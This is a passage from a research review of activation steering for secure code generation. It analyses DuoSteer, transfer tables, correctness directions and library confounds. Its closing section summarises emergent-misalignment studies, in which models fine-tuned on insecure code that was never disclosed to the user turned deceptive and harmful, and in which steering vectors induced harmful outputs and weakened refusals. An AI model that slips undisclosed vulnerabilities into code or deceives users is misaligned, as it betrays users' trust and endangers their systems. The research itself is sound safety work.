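The second term is the same for every program. Apart from a rescaling step that most models apply just before the multiplication, the vector only raises or lowers the scores of particular tokens by fixed amounts. There is no later layer to turn a general signal like "be careful here" into the right repair for the code at hand.

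Making the question mark more likely, which stands in for user input in a safe database query, helps prevent SQL injection but not a buffer overflow in C. At this depth, each weakness would probably need its own vector even if the model had a general concept of security in its middle layers. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* also found a change at this depth. Its vulnerability direction is almost the same from layer 3 to layer 23, with cosines of at least 0.988, but the direction at the final layer is nearly perpendicular to it, and the share of correctly ordered pairs drops to 70%. Any need for separate vectors may therefore come from the choice of layer.

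A small independent experiment on Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, shows what such a token bonus might look like. The experiment used a vector for SQL injection alone, built from 22 pairs of prompts and applied at the last layer. On 18 test prompts in languages including Python, C#, JavaScript and PHP, the share of safe completions rose from 33% to 83%, or from 6 to 15 if each prompt counted once. Another language model judged the completions, with instructions to ignore other syntax errors.

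At normal steering strength, a C# query that had pasted in the department name used a question mark placeholder instead. At double strength, the completion broke down into "AND? AND? AND?" for the rest of the output, roughly as one would expect from a vector that makes question marks more likely. Such a vector would also explain the transfer between programming languages without any abstract concept of injection, because database queries are written in SQL whatever the surrounding language, and the same placeholder often works.

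The prompts were also confounded. Some of the vulnerable ones contained labels such as "Insecure Example" or instructions to complete an "insecure function", so the vector may partly reflect an instruction to write bad code. In a few reassuring spot checks, a factorial function and a greeting message came out unchanged, but the experiment did not test the vector on any other type of vulnerability.

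### The missing transfer table

The experiment that would decide between one vector and many is a table. Each row is the weakness a vector came from, and each column is the weakness that the test tasks invite. Write $S_j$ for the share of secure programs on tasks for weakness $j$ without steering, and $S_{ij}$ for the share when steering with the vector from weakness $i$. The entry is the gain,

$$G_{ij} = S_{ij} - S_j$$

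The diagonal shows how well each vector treats its own weakness, and the other cells show transfer. All vectors need the same length and the same layer. Otherwise a row may look strong only because its vector pushes harder. The main patterns would mean different things:

| Pattern in the table | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Gains only on the diagonal | Each fix is separate, and a pooled vector can only be a bundle of them |
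| Similar gains in every cell | The vectors share something that makes code safer, though it could be general caution |
| Gains in blocks | Related weaknesses share a fix, but there is no single direction for all of them |
| One strong column | That weakness is easy to fix, perhaps by any disturbance |
| Losses away from the diagonal | Fixing one weakness makes another worse, so adding vectors together is risky |

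A row for random vectors would help to interpret a column with large effects, and a row for the pooled vector would show whether one vector works across vulnerability types.

Cosine similarities cannot replace this table. Suppose each vector has length one and consists of a shared part and a part specific to its weakness, with a cosine of 0.1 between any two vectors. The shared part then has length $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$ and the specific part has length $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$. If one unit of either part raises security by 10 points, the gain is 12.6 points in the diagonal cells and 3.2 in the others. If only the shared part affects the model's output, the gain is 3.2 in every cell. The cosines are the same in both cases, but only the first case gives a reason to build separate vectors.

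SVEN would be an awkward source for such a table. Four of its vulnerability types are mostly in Python and five mostly in C, and the Python types are roughly the injection flaws while the C types are roughly the memory errors. If the table split into two blocks, we could not tell whether the vectors were specific to a family of flaws or to a programming language without also testing injection flaws in C. The best layer for detecting a weakness also varies, which complicates the comparison. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* found that it was between layers 9 and 11 for four types, but was the final layer for faulty certificate checks.

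Very little of the table has been filled in. Yu and colleagues report one security score for the whole mixture, so they fill none of their 81 cells. Surgical Repair covers six vulnerability types, which makes 36 cells, but its claims concern only the six on the diagonal. The Phi-1.5 experiment fills one cell. The leave-one-out averages from Lu and colleagues imply that transfer is common within cryptography but don't show which mistakes it occurs between.

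*Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026), which adds a vector to a model's weights instead of its activations, includes tests on weaknesses that its method had not trained on. The results show why security should be scored separately from whether programs work. On a 3B Qwen model, the share of programs that both work and are secure rose from 66.5% to 90.4% on the main weaknesses and from 73.3% to 91.7% on the unseen ones. Almost all the improvement on unseen weaknesses came from an increase in working programs, from 80% to 100%. Among working programs, the secure share rose from 74.9% to 98.8% on the main weaknesses but only from 91.6% to 91.7% on the unseen ones. The high starting point left less room for security to improve, although two rival methods reached 98% and 100% on this measure while producing fewer working programs.

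Filling the table would take no new data, at least for cryptography, because Lu and colleagues already have the repair vectors and the prompts. Running all ten categories' vectors on all 200 prompts, with 30 programs for each combination of vector and prompt, would take 60,000 programs per model, or 600 per cell. If the programs were independent, that would be enough to detect gains of about 6 points. In practice, the smallest detectable gain would be somewhat larger, because each cell would include only 20 different prompts.

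## Telling security apart from functional correctness

Even a complete transfer table could mislead if it counted only vulnerabilities, because a steered model can lower its vulnerability rate by leaving code out. Earlier methods for secure code often have this effect. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) tested four of them and checked the same programs for security and function. One was SVEN, the fine-tuning method for which He and Vechev built the dataset of the same name. When DeepSeek-Coder's original program worked but was insecure, the SVEN version was secure but broken 47% of the time. In three quarters of those cases, the vulnerable code was missing.

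A vector built from safe and vulnerable programs could pick up the same shortcut. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Hao Yan and Ziyu Yao try to avoid this with DuoSteer, a method that uses one vector for security and another for functional correctness. Their main experiments use the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and a smaller replication uses Qwen2.5-Coder 7B.

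### Pairs from the same prompt

Yan and Yao took coding tasks from four existing datasets, one of them designed for fine-tuning models on insecure code, and had the model write ten programs per prompt. They then used CodeQL to label each program as safe or vulnerable. The study covers five types of weakness: path traversal (CWE-022), code injection (CWE-094), cross-site scripting (CWE-079), faulty certificate checks (CWE-295) and unsafe deserialization (CWE-502). Cross-site scripting lets an attacker put a script into a web page that other people open. Faulty certificate checks let a program connect to an impostor. Unsafe deserialization usually involves Python's `pickle`, a library that can run code hidden in the data it loads.

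The probes and steering vectors were built from 4,260 pairs of safe and vulnerable programs, with both programs in a pair written for the same prompt. The shared prompt rules out differences in the task and its wording, but almost everything else can still differ because, unlike in Lu and colleagues' pairs, neither program was edited from the other. GPT-4.1 sorted the pairs by how much the two programs differed. Depending on the weakness type, only 6% to 9% differed by a small edit, and 22% to 50% were substantial rewrites. In one path traversal pair, the vulnerable program appends a product review to a text file, while the safe one saves it to a database through a validated web form. Their differences include storage, libraries and input checking.

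The same pair raises a doubt about the labels. In the printed excerpt, the only variable part of the file name is a product number, and the web framework only accepts whole numbers there, so an attacker could not use it to reach another folder. In a second pair, the "safe" program unpacks an archive after checking that each entry is a regular file. A regular file whose name begins with `../` would still end up outside the folder, at least in Python versions before 3.14. Version 3.14 blocks such names by default. Two examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but both concern path traversal, where DuoSteer works worst.

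CodeQL also misses many vulnerabilities. Dai and colleagues inspected a sample of programs by hand and found that CodeQL had caught only 2 of the 21 vulnerable ones, though it raised no false alarms. Many of the "safe" halves in these pairs may therefore be vulnerable too. Yan and Yao use CodeQL to score the steered programs as well, and they describe the result as a rate of detectable vulnerabilities.

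### Where security can be read

The linear probes used activations averaged over a program's tokens. A separate probe for each weakness type distinguished safe from vulnerable programs in validation pairs with 71% to 87% accuracy at the best layer. Yan and Yao also trained probes on the outputs of individual attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024. Probes on 960 heads reached 65% accuracy for faulty certificate checks. No head reached that level for path traversal, although whole layers still carried a signal.

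In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, which used C code from before and after a fix, security was much harder for a probe to detect than what a program does. A probe ranked a random vulnerable program above a random secure one only about 65% of the time. The same kind of probe was far better at telling two weakness types apart, with a median score of 88% on vulnerable code alone.

Yet that study's vulnerability direction orders 87% to 88% of pairs correctly. If the scores are normally distributed, the two results imply that roughly nine tenths of the variation along the direction comes from what the two programs in a pair share, so security explains little of a single program's score.

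The 65% and the 71% to 87% are not directly comparable, because the studies use different programming languages and score probes differently. But the programs in Yan and Yao's pairs differ in many more ways than a program and its patched version do. A probe can use these extra confounds, so we would expect its accuracy to be higher.

Their probes also read finished programs, so, like the repair vectors behind CrypSteer, they may reflect a choice the model has already made rather than what led to it.

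### Which heads drive the choice

To find the heads that affect the choice, Yan and Yao switched them off one at a time. The technique, causal head knockout, measures how much the model prefers a safe program to a vulnerable one with and without a given head. Let $L(r \mid p)$ be the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to program $r$ after prompt $p$. The model's preference for the safe program is the margin

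$$m = L(r_{\text{safe}} \mid p) - L(r_{\text{vuln}} \mid p)$$

They then set the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ to zero at every token of the program and compute the margin again. The head's causal effect is the average change over the pairs:

$$\Delta^{(\ell,j)} = \mathbb{E}\left[m^{(\ell,j)} - m\right]$$

Suppose the model assigns the safe program -0.50 per token and the vulnerable one -0.48, a margin of -0.02. Without the head, the values are -0.53 and -0.49, a margin of -0.04. The effect of removing the head is -0.02, so the head was promoting the safe program. In this test, the model only scores text that the researchers supply.

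For each weakness type, they ran the test on the 256 heads with the best probe accuracy. A head's rank by probe accuracy had almost no relation to its causal effect, with Spearman correlations (a measure of how well two rankings agree) between -0.072 and 0.023. The most influential head for each type ranked between 64th and 249th by probe accuracy, so steering only the few top-ranked heads would have missed it.

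The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it uses signed effects, which are negative for heads that promote safe code and positive for heads that promote vulnerable code. If the most readable heads had large effects in both directions, the correlation would still be close to zero. It therefore shows that probe accuracy doesn't predict the direction of a head's effect, but leaves open whether it predicts the size. The most influential heads have low probe ranks, which suggests that it doesn't, but this is based on only five heads. The test also skipped the 768 least readable heads, which could include other influential ones.

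Knockout doesn't remove confounds from the pairs either. The margin averages over all the tokens in both programs, so if the safe programs use web forms, a head that favours web forms over text files will appear to promote security. For this step, Yan and Yao also added pairs whose vulnerable program came from a prompt asking for a vulnerability, which reintroduced the prompting differences they had removed from the vectors.

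Even so, good probe accuracy is a poor reason to steer at a particular place or along a particular direction. For unsafe deserialization, adding the difference of means at layer 9 lowered the vulnerability rate from 64.7% to 39.2%, while adding the probe's weight vector at the same layer and strength lowered it only to 58.8%. This agrees with what Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness and sentiment. In medical questions, Liu found that probes and difference-of-means vectors classified failures about equally well (51.2% and 51.5%) despite their different geometry, so accuracy was no basis for choosing which direction to steer along.

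### Steering with a security vector alone

The steering tests use 51 tasks for each weakness type, or 70 for path traversal, from a benchmark called SecCodePLT. The model writes one program per task. CodeQL checks it for the target weakness, and GPT-4.1 judges whether it does the task, with instructions to ignore security problems. In a sample of 500 programs, the judge agreed with a human 467 times. Each cell below gives the percentage of vulnerable programs and then the percentage of correct ones:

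| Weakness | Unsteered | Security vector, heads chosen by probe | Security vector, heads chosen by knockout | Two vectors (DuoSteer) | One joint vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 / 72.9 | 34.3 / 77.1 | 27.1 / 54.3 | 30.0 / 61.4 | 40.0 / 55.7 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 / 90.2 | 52.9 / 90.2 | 17.6 / 78.4 | 3.9 / 82.3 | 49.0 / 84.3 |
| Code injection | 51.0 / 25.5 | 45.1 / 25.5 | 33.3 / 9.8 | 37.2 / 27.5 | 55.0 / 23.5 |
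| Faulty certificate checks | 5.9 / 41.2 | 9.8 / 55.2 | 7.8 / 60.8 | 7.8 / 60.8 | 13.7 / 41.2 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7 / 58.8 | 23.5 / 70.6 | 19.6 / 54.9 | 0.0 / 94.1 | 49.0 / 74.5 |

The second and third columns of results both use a difference-of-means vector for each head, but the researchers add it to different heads and at different strengths. The vulnerability rate falls by an average of 20.8 points with heads chosen by knockout and 8.8 points with heads chosen by probe. This supports the claim that knockout finds the heads that matter for security.

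But those heads matter for correctness too. The knockout version reduces correctness in all four weakness types where it reduces vulnerabilities. For code injection, the number of correct programs drops from 13 of 51 to 5.

To compare methods, Yan and Yao multiply the share of correct programs by the share of safe ones. By this score, heads chosen by probe do better than heads chosen by knockout on three of the five types, because they damage correctness less. But the product equals the share of programs that are both correct and safe only if the two properties are independent. Of the unsteered deserialization programs, 58.8% are correct and 35.3% are safe. The product is 20.8%, but the share that are both could be anything from zero to 35.3%. CodeGuard+ instead counts the programs that are both correct and safe.

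One likely reason for the loss of correctness is that the safe and vulnerable programs in the security pairs aren't matched for correctness. Some programs are safe only because they are incomplete. If the safe programs fail at their tasks more often than the vulnerable ones, the difference of means will contain a component that points away from correctness. Using only pairs in which both programs work would remove this confound, but Yan and Yao used a different method.

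### Adding a vector for correctness

They kept the security vector as it was and built a second one from safe programs only, subtracting the average for incorrect programs from the average for correct ones. Because CodeQL had passed both sides, security should mostly cancel. They ran a separate knockout search for this vector and then added both, each at its own heads and with its own strength:

$$\mathbf{z} \leftarrow \mathbf{z} + \alpha_s\frac{\mathbf{v}_{\text{safe}}}{\sigma} + \alpha_c\frac{\mathbf{v}_{\text{correct}}}{\sigma}$$

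Here $\mathbf{z}$ is a head's output, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each of its components. A head on only one of the two lists gets only that list's term.

On unsafe deserialization, steering with both vectors cuts the number of vulnerable programs from 33 of 51 to none and raises the number of correct ones from 30 to 48. The unit test pass rate on the same programs rises less, from 62.7% to 88.2%. On cross-site scripting, the share of vulnerable programs falls nearly as much, from 54.9% to 3.9%, but correctness also drops somewhat. The method fails on path traversal, where it removes only 2 of 23 vulnerable programs and loses 8 of 51 correct ones. On faulty certificate checks, adding the correctness vector changes neither the vulnerability rate nor the correctness rate.

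The second vector may not represent correctness in general. Too few of the model's safe programs were also correct to give a reliable vector, so Yan and Yao steered the model with the security vector and collected more safe programs from the output. Some of the incorrect programs may therefore be incorrect because of the steering, and a vector that points from those programs to correct ones could mainly undo that damage. Such a vector would be useful in practice but less general than a correctness concept. Yan and Yao also don't state whether both programs in each pair answer the same prompt. If the prompts differ, the vector may also capture task difficulty.

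The correctness vector also affects security. On unsafe deserialization, adding it removed the last 19.6% of vulnerabilities, and it was set to a strength of 5, compared with 3 for the security vector. Steering with the correctness vector alone would show how much of the security gain comes from it, but the study didn't test this.

The cosines between the two vectors do not explain this. Their averages over the 32 most influential security heads range from -0.20 for path traversal to +0.15 for code injection. A head's output has 128 numbers, so two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.09 in absolute value. Averages of -0.20 or +0.15 over 32 heads are unlikely to be chance, but even at -0.20, one vector's direction accounts for only 4% of the other's squared length. Wendlinger and colleagues also found little overlap on Llama 3.1 with their multiple-choice vectors.

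Yan and Yao argue that when the security and correctness vectors are slightly opposed, the correctness vector adds a small component that strengthens the security effect. The arithmetic implies that this component should weaken the effect. For cross-site scripting, the cosine between the vectors is -0.12, and the steering strengths are 2 for security and 3 for correctness. If the vectors are equally long, a head that receives both moves 2 units along the security direction and 0.36 units back. Security should get slightly worse, yet the vulnerability rate fell from 17.6% to 3.9%. The improvement must come from something other than the overlap at those heads, such as the correctness vector's effect at other heads or in later layers.

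The signs of the cosines fit the security vector's effects on correctness fairly well. The cosine is negative for path traversal and cross-site scripting, where the vector sharply lowers correctness, and positive for certificate checks, where the vector raises it. Code injection is an exception because its cosine is positive but the vector greatly lowers correctness.

### One vector for both goals

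A simpler way to target both security and correctness is to subtract the average of vulnerable, incorrect programs from the average of safe, correct ones. Yan and Yao tested this joint vector at the heads they had selected by knockout search. It scored worse than DuoSteer on all five weakness types and raised the vulnerability rate on three of them, including path traversal, where correctness also fell. At strengths above 3, the model produced empty strings, repeated tokens or other unusable output on every type.

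The DuoSteer study concludes that one direction forces a fixed trade-off between the two goals. Its comparison supports using separate vectors, but it changes several things at once. DuoSteer adds the correctness vector at different heads from the security vector and has a second strength setting. The study's grid for a single vector has 4 head counts and 5 strengths, or 20 combinations. A second vector raises that to at least 100, and a method with more settings has more chances to get a good result by luck. A fairer test would add both vectors at the same heads and tune only their ratio.

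Yan and Yao also argue that the two goals depend on largely separate heads. Their two lists of heads share 4 of 32 for path traversal and 25 of 64 for deserialization. If both lists came from the same 256 candidates, random selection would give overlaps of about 4 and 16. The deserialization lists therefore overlap more than expected by chance, and DuoSteer works best on that task. Separate heads may help, but they don't seem necessary for a good result.

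### Whether correctness has a direction

The idea that correctness affects what a security vector captures assumes that models also represent correctness as a direction. Several studies have found that correctness can be read from activations. *On LLMs Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) contrasts correct and incorrect programs for the same tasks in four models. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) finds the signal at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any code. Since there is no program to assess yet, the probe must be detecting something like how difficult the task is for the model. The signal was not just prompt length, since it remained after a correction for that.

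It is less clear whether such a direction can improve code. *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* (ICML 2026) claims in its abstract that a one-dimensional subspace mediates correctness in two Qwen2.5-Coder models. Adding the direction raised the share of tasks solved at the first attempt by up to 15.6% in the 1.5B model and 11.0% in the 7B model. Subtracting it lowered the share by up to 12.9% and 11.7%, respectively. Yan and Yao used the same 7B model for their replication. If these results hold up, a "security" vector with some correctness mixed in could make the 7B model's programs work more often, as the SCS-Code vector did on Llama 3.1.

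*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) found no such gain. It studied six diffusion models, which refine a whole program over several passes instead of writing it token by token. A probe could detect correctness in all six. In DiffuCoder, it could do so even when the correct and incorrect programs differed only by small changes, such as `<` becoming `<=`, so it was not just detecting style. But steering DiffuCoder towards correct programs reduced the share of tasks solved from 43.3% to 38.8%. Ten random vectors of the same length gave an average of 42.9%, and steering towards incorrect programs gave 29.8%.

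The difference may come from the type of model or from the extraction method. In both studies, though, steering in the reverse direction does harm, which is weak evidence for a correctness concept because there are many ways to break a program. An improvement is stronger evidence. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) steered a smaller Gemma model with a learned feature for correct code. This fixed 4.0% of the incorrect programs and broke 14.7% of the correct ones.

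Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general verdict of "correct" is too coarse to repair code, because one program needs a different loop condition and another a different algorithm. The same problem applies to security, where a single "secure" direction would have to lead to an escaping function in one program and a path check in another. DuoSteer uses separate vectors for each weakness type, so its results don't show whether a general security direction could do this.

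### Security hints shift activations another way

If a vector represents the model's concept of security, an instruction that makes the model write secure code should shift its activations along that vector. Yan and Yao tested this by adding a list of pitfalls to the prompt. They selected the tasks where the model wrote a vulnerable program without the list and a safe one with it, then measured how the output of the most influential security head changed. The change was several times larger than the usual variation between prompts, but its absolute cosine similarity with the security vector was below 0.02 for every weakness type.

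They take this to mean that prompting and steering work through different parts of the model's computation and could complement each other. But it could also mean that the security vector does not represent security. Each measurement compares activations on a safe program with activations on a vulnerable one for the same task, which is the same contrast that produced the vector. If the vector represented security, it should have appeared again on these new tasks, but the new difference between safe and vulnerable programs had nothing in common with it.

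The test covers only one head per weakness type, and the hints may lead to different repairs from those in the training pairs. Some results also rest on few programs. Only three of the unsteered programs had faulty certificate checks, so that average includes at most three cases. The cosines are also surprisingly low. Two unrelated vectors of 128 numbers would have a cosine under 0.02 only about 18% of the time, and all five pairs would do so about once in 5,500 tries. Such values would be unremarkable if the cosines compare residual-stream vectors, which have 4,096 numbers. Either way, there is no sign of a shared security direction at these heads.

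Combining hints with DuoSteer beat DuoSteer alone only on path traversal and code injection. On deserialization, hints alone cut the vulnerability rate to 11.8% but left only 15.7% of programs correct. Adding DuoSteer raised the product score from 13.8 to 52.6, but DuoSteer without hints reached 94.1.

### Security or the choice of library

The two large successes have something in common. GPT-4.1 also classified the pairs by how the safe program avoids the flaw. It might replace a dangerous function, add a check or delete the dangerous part. The table shows these shares in percent, next to the results of the security vector at heads chosen by knockout:

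| Weakness | Replaces a function | Adds a check | Unclear | Vulnerable, unsteered | Change with security vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialization | 71 | 10 | 14 | 64.7 | -45.1 |
| Cross-site scripting | 32 | 44 | 21 | 54.9 | -37.3 |
| Code injection | 58 | 15 | 20 | 51.0 | -17.7 |
| Path traversal | 12 | 19 | 64 | 32.9 | -5.8 |
| Faulty certificate checks | 11 | 23 | 58 | 5.9 | +1.9 |

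The vector has the largest effect on deserialization, where most repairs replace `pickle` or something similar. The effect is smaller on code injection, which also involves many replacements, but Yan and Yao note that these are much more varied. We would expect this if the vectors represented particular functions, because the average points away from `pickle` when one replacement recurs, but each of many different replacements contributes only a little to it. The vector has little effect on the two types where most repairs fit no single pattern.

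Models do have directions for such choices. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, built difference-of-means vectors from prompts that asked for one of two competing libraries, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, or one of two languages, Python or C++. Adding the vectors shifted the model's choice when the prompt left it open, and often even when the prompt explicitly asked for the other option. The experiments did not involve security. Two of their three models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the same families and sizes that Yan and Yao steered.

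A security vector built from pairs that consistently differ in which library they use will therefore contain a component that can change the library by itself. Rahman and colleagues also found that it was easier to make models use common libraries than rare ones. If the same holds for security vectors, steering should work best on weaknesses that have a popular safe alternative. For example, a model can often replace `pickle` with the very common `json`.

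A vector that encodes "avoid `pickle`" is useful for reducing vulnerabilities, but it is narrower than a security concept. Testing the vector on tasks that use `pickle` safely, on a file that the program itself has just written, would help to tell the two apart, because only a vector for avoiding the library should switch them to `json`. Another option is to build the vector from pairs that replace an unsafe way of reading YAML files, leave out every pair with `pickle`, and test it on `pickle` tasks. The correctness gain on deserialization also needs an explanation, since avoiding a library doesn't normally make a program work. The gain could occur if the tests require a data format that the safe library handles and `pickle` does not. Checking the 18 newly correct programs would settle this.

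Pairing a vulnerable program with its fix introduces another confound. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* points out that its vulnerability direction may partly capture general signs of code changes, because every secure program is a later version of a vulnerable one. Refactoring, which reorganises code without fixing a flaw, would be a good control, but the only suitable dataset for C++ has 16 examples. Yan and Yao's pairs avoid this problem because neither program is a revision of the other.

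### Small tests and tuned settings

Yan and Yao present further evidence that the kind of repair matters. The more pairs of a weakness type involve moderate restructuring, the more the security vector reduces vulnerabilities, with a Spearman correlation of -0.90. But with only five weakness types, a random order would give a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, 8% of the time. The reductions also follow the same order as the unsteered vulnerability rates, so part of the pattern may just reflect how much there was to fix. That probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the relative reductions range from 18% for path traversal to 70% for deserialization.

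The test sets are small too. With 51 tasks, one program changes the vulnerability rate by two percentage points, and finding no vulnerable programs is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%. The gains on cross-site scripting and deserialization are far too large to be chance, and these two types account for almost nine tenths of the total reduction in vulnerability rates. The abstract gives an average reduction of 26.9 points, but the results in the table average 26.1. The larger figure seems to come from counting the 1.9-point rise on certificate checks as a fall.

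The main results use settings chosen on the test tasks, so they show the best that the method can do. Yan and Yao also reran the test with settings chosen on 100 separate pairs per weakness type. The settings for deserialization didn't change, and its product score stayed 73.3 points above the unsteered model's. The gain fell from 38.4 to 35.2 points on cross-site scripting, from 17.2 to 11.0 on certificate checks, and from 4.7 to 0.9 on code injection. Path traversal still scored worse than without steering. Tuning on the test set therefore accounts for most of the small gain on code injection, but it doesn't explain the two largest gains.

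The method of choosing tokens matters more. The main tests always use the most likely token. With ordinary random sampling, the product score for deserialization rises from 9.7 to 39.6 instead of from 20.8 to 94.1. The result for cross-site scripting is more robust to sampling. Its vulnerability rate falls from 66.7% to 7.8%, and correctness rises slightly. On Qwen2.5-Coder, DuoSteer improves the score for every vulnerability type, but the gain on deserialization is only 14.0 points.

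The study also mentions two random controls, a random vector and a random choice of heads. Yan and Yao write that, as they had expected, neither reduced vulnerabilities, but they give no figures. Correctness figures would help explain the results on certificate checks, where the security vector raised correctness by 14 to 20 points with either choice of heads, and by 16 points when they added it to a whole layer. If a random vector raised correctness as much, the gain would not come from a security or correctness direction.

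## Insecure code and harmful intent

A flaw in a program is also evidence about the person who wrote it. A programmer who leaves a vulnerability in a login page may be careless, or may plan to exploit it later. If a model represents the difference between carelessness and malice, a vector built from secure and insecure code could contain a component for harmful intent, and steering with that vector could change answers unrelated to code.

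The main reason to take this possibility seriously is *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further, changing its weights) on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer containing a vulnerability that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. The resulting model also misbehaved on topics unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice.

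Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence. The coherence threshold was there to exclude gibberish. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) reports 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

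### The same code for a security class

Betley and colleagues trained two control models. One learned from secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure answers, but the users in its training data asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither model became broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that the legitimate purpose explains the insecure code without malice from the assistant.

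This control matters for steering because it holds the code fixed. Both training sets contain the same unsafe calls, missing checks, libraries and program lengths, so none of these can explain why only one set led to harmful answers. The cause must involve how the code relates to the request.

The two cases differ in more than intent. An assistant that slips a flaw into a program also disregards what the user wanted and hides it, while an assistant asked for insecure code for teaching does as it is told. The harmful answers might therefore come from a representation of deception or disobedience. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated the effect on GPT-4o and found the largest increase on a deception benchmark, at 23.1 percentage points, compared with 13.4 on a general alignment benchmark. This result suggests that the model may treat undisclosed insecure code as something closer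 to deception.

The teaching request also prevents misalignment less reliably than it first seemed to. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching data and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. When they wrapped the same questions in a note about preparing class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note. The result varies between models, since the rate in GPT-4o was only 0.3%, but plain questions can miss a harmful tendency that appears in contexts that resemble the training data. The effect was larger in GPT-4o models trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat, which gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time by default and 25.0% of the time when a system prompt asked for the answer inside a Python template.

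Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 functions with unintended vulnerabilities, which people had written for real projects. After they excluded models that had become incoherent, misalignment was below 1%. However, fine-tuning on code that GPT-4o had deliberately made insecure produced broad misalignment.

The datasets differ in too many other ways for us to conclude that accidental flaws don't convey malice. The human functions came without their surrounding code, and GPT-4o generated the requests afterwards. The flaws in the human functions may also be harder to detect, and an undetected flaw gives a model no basis for inferring anything about the code's author. However, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick the functions it judged most insecure, so a model is unlikely to miss every flaw.

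### Directions for harmful behaviour

Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked inside the model for the cause of emergent misalignment in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). According to Wang and colleagues' description of the method, Soligo's team took a misaligned model and subtracted its average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector to the original model made it misaligned, and removing its direction from several other misaligned models made them less misaligned.

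Wang and colleagues at OpenAI started with a sparse autoencoder, a learned dictionary of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o. They steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity on the evaluation questions increased most after fine-tuning, and identified the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The most effective, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotes from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to make a chatbot play one. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. Several of the other nine concern sarcasm or bad advice given as a joke, and none is obviously about software.

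They suggest that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a malicious one because such a character would plausibly write that code, and the model also adopts the character's other behaviour. In a related experiment, they rewarded a version of the reasoning model o3-mini for writing insecure code, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features raised misalignment rates to as much as 62% in well-behaved models and brought misaligned ones back almost to normal.

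Directions from different training sets agree only partly, and insecure code differs most from the rest. Agreement is strongest among models trained on bad advice. Nadaf compared three, trained on medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, and found that fine-tuning had shifted their activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 against 0.11 for random changes of the same kind. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) also finds that advice datasets cluster together, generally far from insecure code. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature was also active in the insecure-code model, but that model had the most unusual overall pattern of features and the most unusual behaviour. It was less misaligned than the advice models and more inclined to talk about control or invading privacy than to give harmful advice.

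A result from Wang and colleagues suggests that a model can lose most of its general harmfulness but keep some of its tendency to write insecure code. They took the model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and briefly trained it on correct health advice. Its misaligned answers fell to 0.5%, but it still wrote insecure code more often than a copy retrained on secure code.

### Vectors taken from insecure-code models

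Two studies built vectors from models trained on insecure code, but neither measured exactly the outcome needed to answer this question. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four small models on the Betley data. The vector was the fine-tuned model's average activation minus the original model's, on 115 prompts unrelated to programming. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced the number of affected responses by 21 to 51 out of 115. Adding it to the original models raised the number from 4 to 14 in one model and had no effect in the other three.

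A response counted as affected, however, if it contained stray code or referred to insecure code. A vector for "answer with code" would pass this test without representing harm. Syed's control, the same training on secure code, should have exposed this problem, and its effect size was exactly zero. An exact zero is suspicious because training on thousands of programs would normally change the activations at least slightly.

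Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, measured harm more directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, then compared its activations with the original model's on the coding requests without answers. Adding the average difference to the original model's activations made it give harmful responses in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks, where it had almost never done so before. Overall, the steered model gave harmful responses more often than the fine-tuned model.

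These benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so a high score means the model stopped refusing. Betley's model produced harmful content in reply to innocent questions, which is stronger evidence of malice. Refusal is also easy to disturb. Cao and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which even random vectors weakened it.

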